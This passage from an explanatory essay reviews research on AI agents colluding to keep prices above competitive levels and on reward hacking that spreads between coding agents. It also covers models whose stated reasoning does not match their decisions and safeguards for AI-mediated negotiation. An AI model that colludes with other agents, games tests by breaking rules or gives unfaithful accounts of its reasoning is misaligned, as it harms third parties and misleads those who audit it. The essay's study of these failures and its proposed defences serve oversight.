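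Other studies find that people buy tokens shortly before a vote. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) found that control of the majority of tokens shifted in the days before 14.81% of 8,116 votes. Cong and colleagues found that trading rose by 16.8% in the month before a proposal, and by 52.5% among the largest voters. Organisations with more unusual trading lost 18.9% more of their deposits after one market crash and 4.6% more after another. But Cong and colleagues could not fully separate people buying votes from traders who bought because they expected the price to rise.

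### AI agents that keep prices high

AI agents can reach collusive results without anyone asking them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but not that its competitor was an AI. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for itself. The agents could not exchange messages.

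In 42 runs, the agents generally charged more than competing firms would. Small changes in the wording of their instructions made a large difference. When the instructions emphasised profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. When they mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. The main result held in a later test with GPT-5.2.

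Agents can keep prices high without enforcing a cartel, as Tran and Yu (2026) show in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and checked whether its rival retaliated. Of nine language-model agents with no special training for the pricing game, only one retaliated. Two kinds of small trained model earned the same cartel profits when paired with their own copies, but only one kind retaliated, and only in four of nine training runs. Agents may keep prices high out of habit, or because they misread the market. In that case, changing their instructions might be enough to lower prices, whereas a real cartel would survive until its members no longer feared retaliation.

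Agents seem to collude more easily when they are alike. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with open-source language models that repeatedly set prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
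| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience create opportunities for trades over time, but here they made collusion weaker. But having more agents does not always help prevent collusion. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms all run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices were still 12% to 32% above the competitive level.

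Replacing the agents can end collusion without lowering prices. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), three pairs of agents had prices in a collusive range for all 30 further rounds when neither agent was replaced, 9 rounds when one was replaced, and 1 round when both were. But the new agents charged more than a monopoly would.

These experiments concern prices, but agents bargaining over decisions might similarly learn never to oppose each other's favourite proposals, at a third stakeholder's expense. They would also be able to talk to each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites an auction experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages, and less under regulatory oversight.

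### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

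In the main team experiment, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents using the same model worked alone, 7% cheated. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, with 34% of the agents who then saw them cheating anyway. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

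Cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem that had no record of teammates' work. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

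Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid's agents were solving coding problems, so the results don't show that negotiating agents would copy a false claim or a broken promise. A cheat also gave them working code for a test they could not pass honestly, whereas a negotiator usually has honest alternatives and a counterpart who may object. The findings are most relevant to groups whose agents can read a shared record of past deals. If an agent exaggerates its needs and the record shows the mediator accepted the claim, other agents might treat this as permission to do the same. Marking the claim as rejected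 may not be enough, so the record should also state which rule it broke.

### One model on every side

A mediator could collude with one party by steering proposals in that party's favour, perhaps in return for more business. The two might collude even without an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Similarly, a mediator and A's agent could each learn to exploit the tendency of B's agent to accept the first reasonable offer.

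The danger grows if one model family represents A and B and also mediates between them. A bias in the model could affect the proposal, B's assessment of it and any check by another copy of the model. The agents may also predict one another more easily. The post *quadratic voting and collusion* points out that two agents that can accurately predict each other's choices could keep a pact without any proof afterwards. Using different sizes of one model may not help much, since Keppo and colleagues found almost as much collusion between a larger and a smaller model as between two of the same size. The group could instead use a mediator from a different developer and let each stakeholder choose its own agent, though models from different developers may still share some biases.

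### Secrecy or proof?

A secret ballot makes it harder to sell a vote, because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. It also tempts allies to cheat each other. If one of the two quadratic voting allies spends all 4 units on its own issue while the other keeps the pact, the cheating ally's issue gets 3.41 votes instead of 2.83, and the other ally's issue gets 1.41 instead of 2.83. Most token-governed organisations publish their votes, which, as DL News notes, makes it possible to reward people for voting a certain way.

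Secrecy only partly protects against collusion. People often keep promises that nobody can check, and in a group of five, the totals alone may reveal how someone voted. AI agents add another weakness, because a vote buyer might demand to see an agent's instructions or records.

The larger problem is that secret ballots prevent checks on permitted trades as well as on bought votes. If B can't prove to a buyer how it voted, it can't prove to A that it kept its side of a permitted swap either. Any proof that made swaps enforceable would also let a buyer confirm a purchased vote. The mediator could carry out the swap and publish only the totals, which would avoid revealing each ballot, but the parties would then have to trust the mediator and whoever runs it.

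A public register of deals takes the opposite approach. C could see that A and B had made a swap, object to it and look for patterns, such as two stakeholders who always support each other. But the register would also reveal what A and B care about most, and it would leave out any deal they kept secret. A group could use a register for the trades it permits and secret ballots for votes that nobody may trade. Storable votes avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure, since a group that uses them can keep every ballot secret.

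Identity checks stop one stakeholder from collecting several budgets, but they don't stop different people from pooling theirs. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* proposes measuring power by grouping voters whose interests align, including those who have taken a bribe from the same buyer. This could reveal that five seemingly separate voters are acting together. But voters who agree without colluding would also look like a bloc, so the measure is better for deciding whom to investigate than for taking votes away.

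An independent auditor could investigate, but would need more than the agents' explanations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a comparison in which the most collusive model's stated reasoning included an explicit intention to cooperate but did not faithfully reflect its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

Auditors can learn more by testing what agents do, as Tran and Yu did. An auditor could run the mediator on copies of a past case with A's and B's positions swapped, and check whether its proposals favoured the same party each time. This would take many runs, because models do not always give the same answer to the same input. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies without forcing any change, models on their own servers gave matching answers 94% to 98% of the time, but models accessed through OpenAI's service matched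 only 23% to 45% of the time. The auditor would also need access to the mediator and to confidential cases, so the stakeholders should agree on that access before they start trading.
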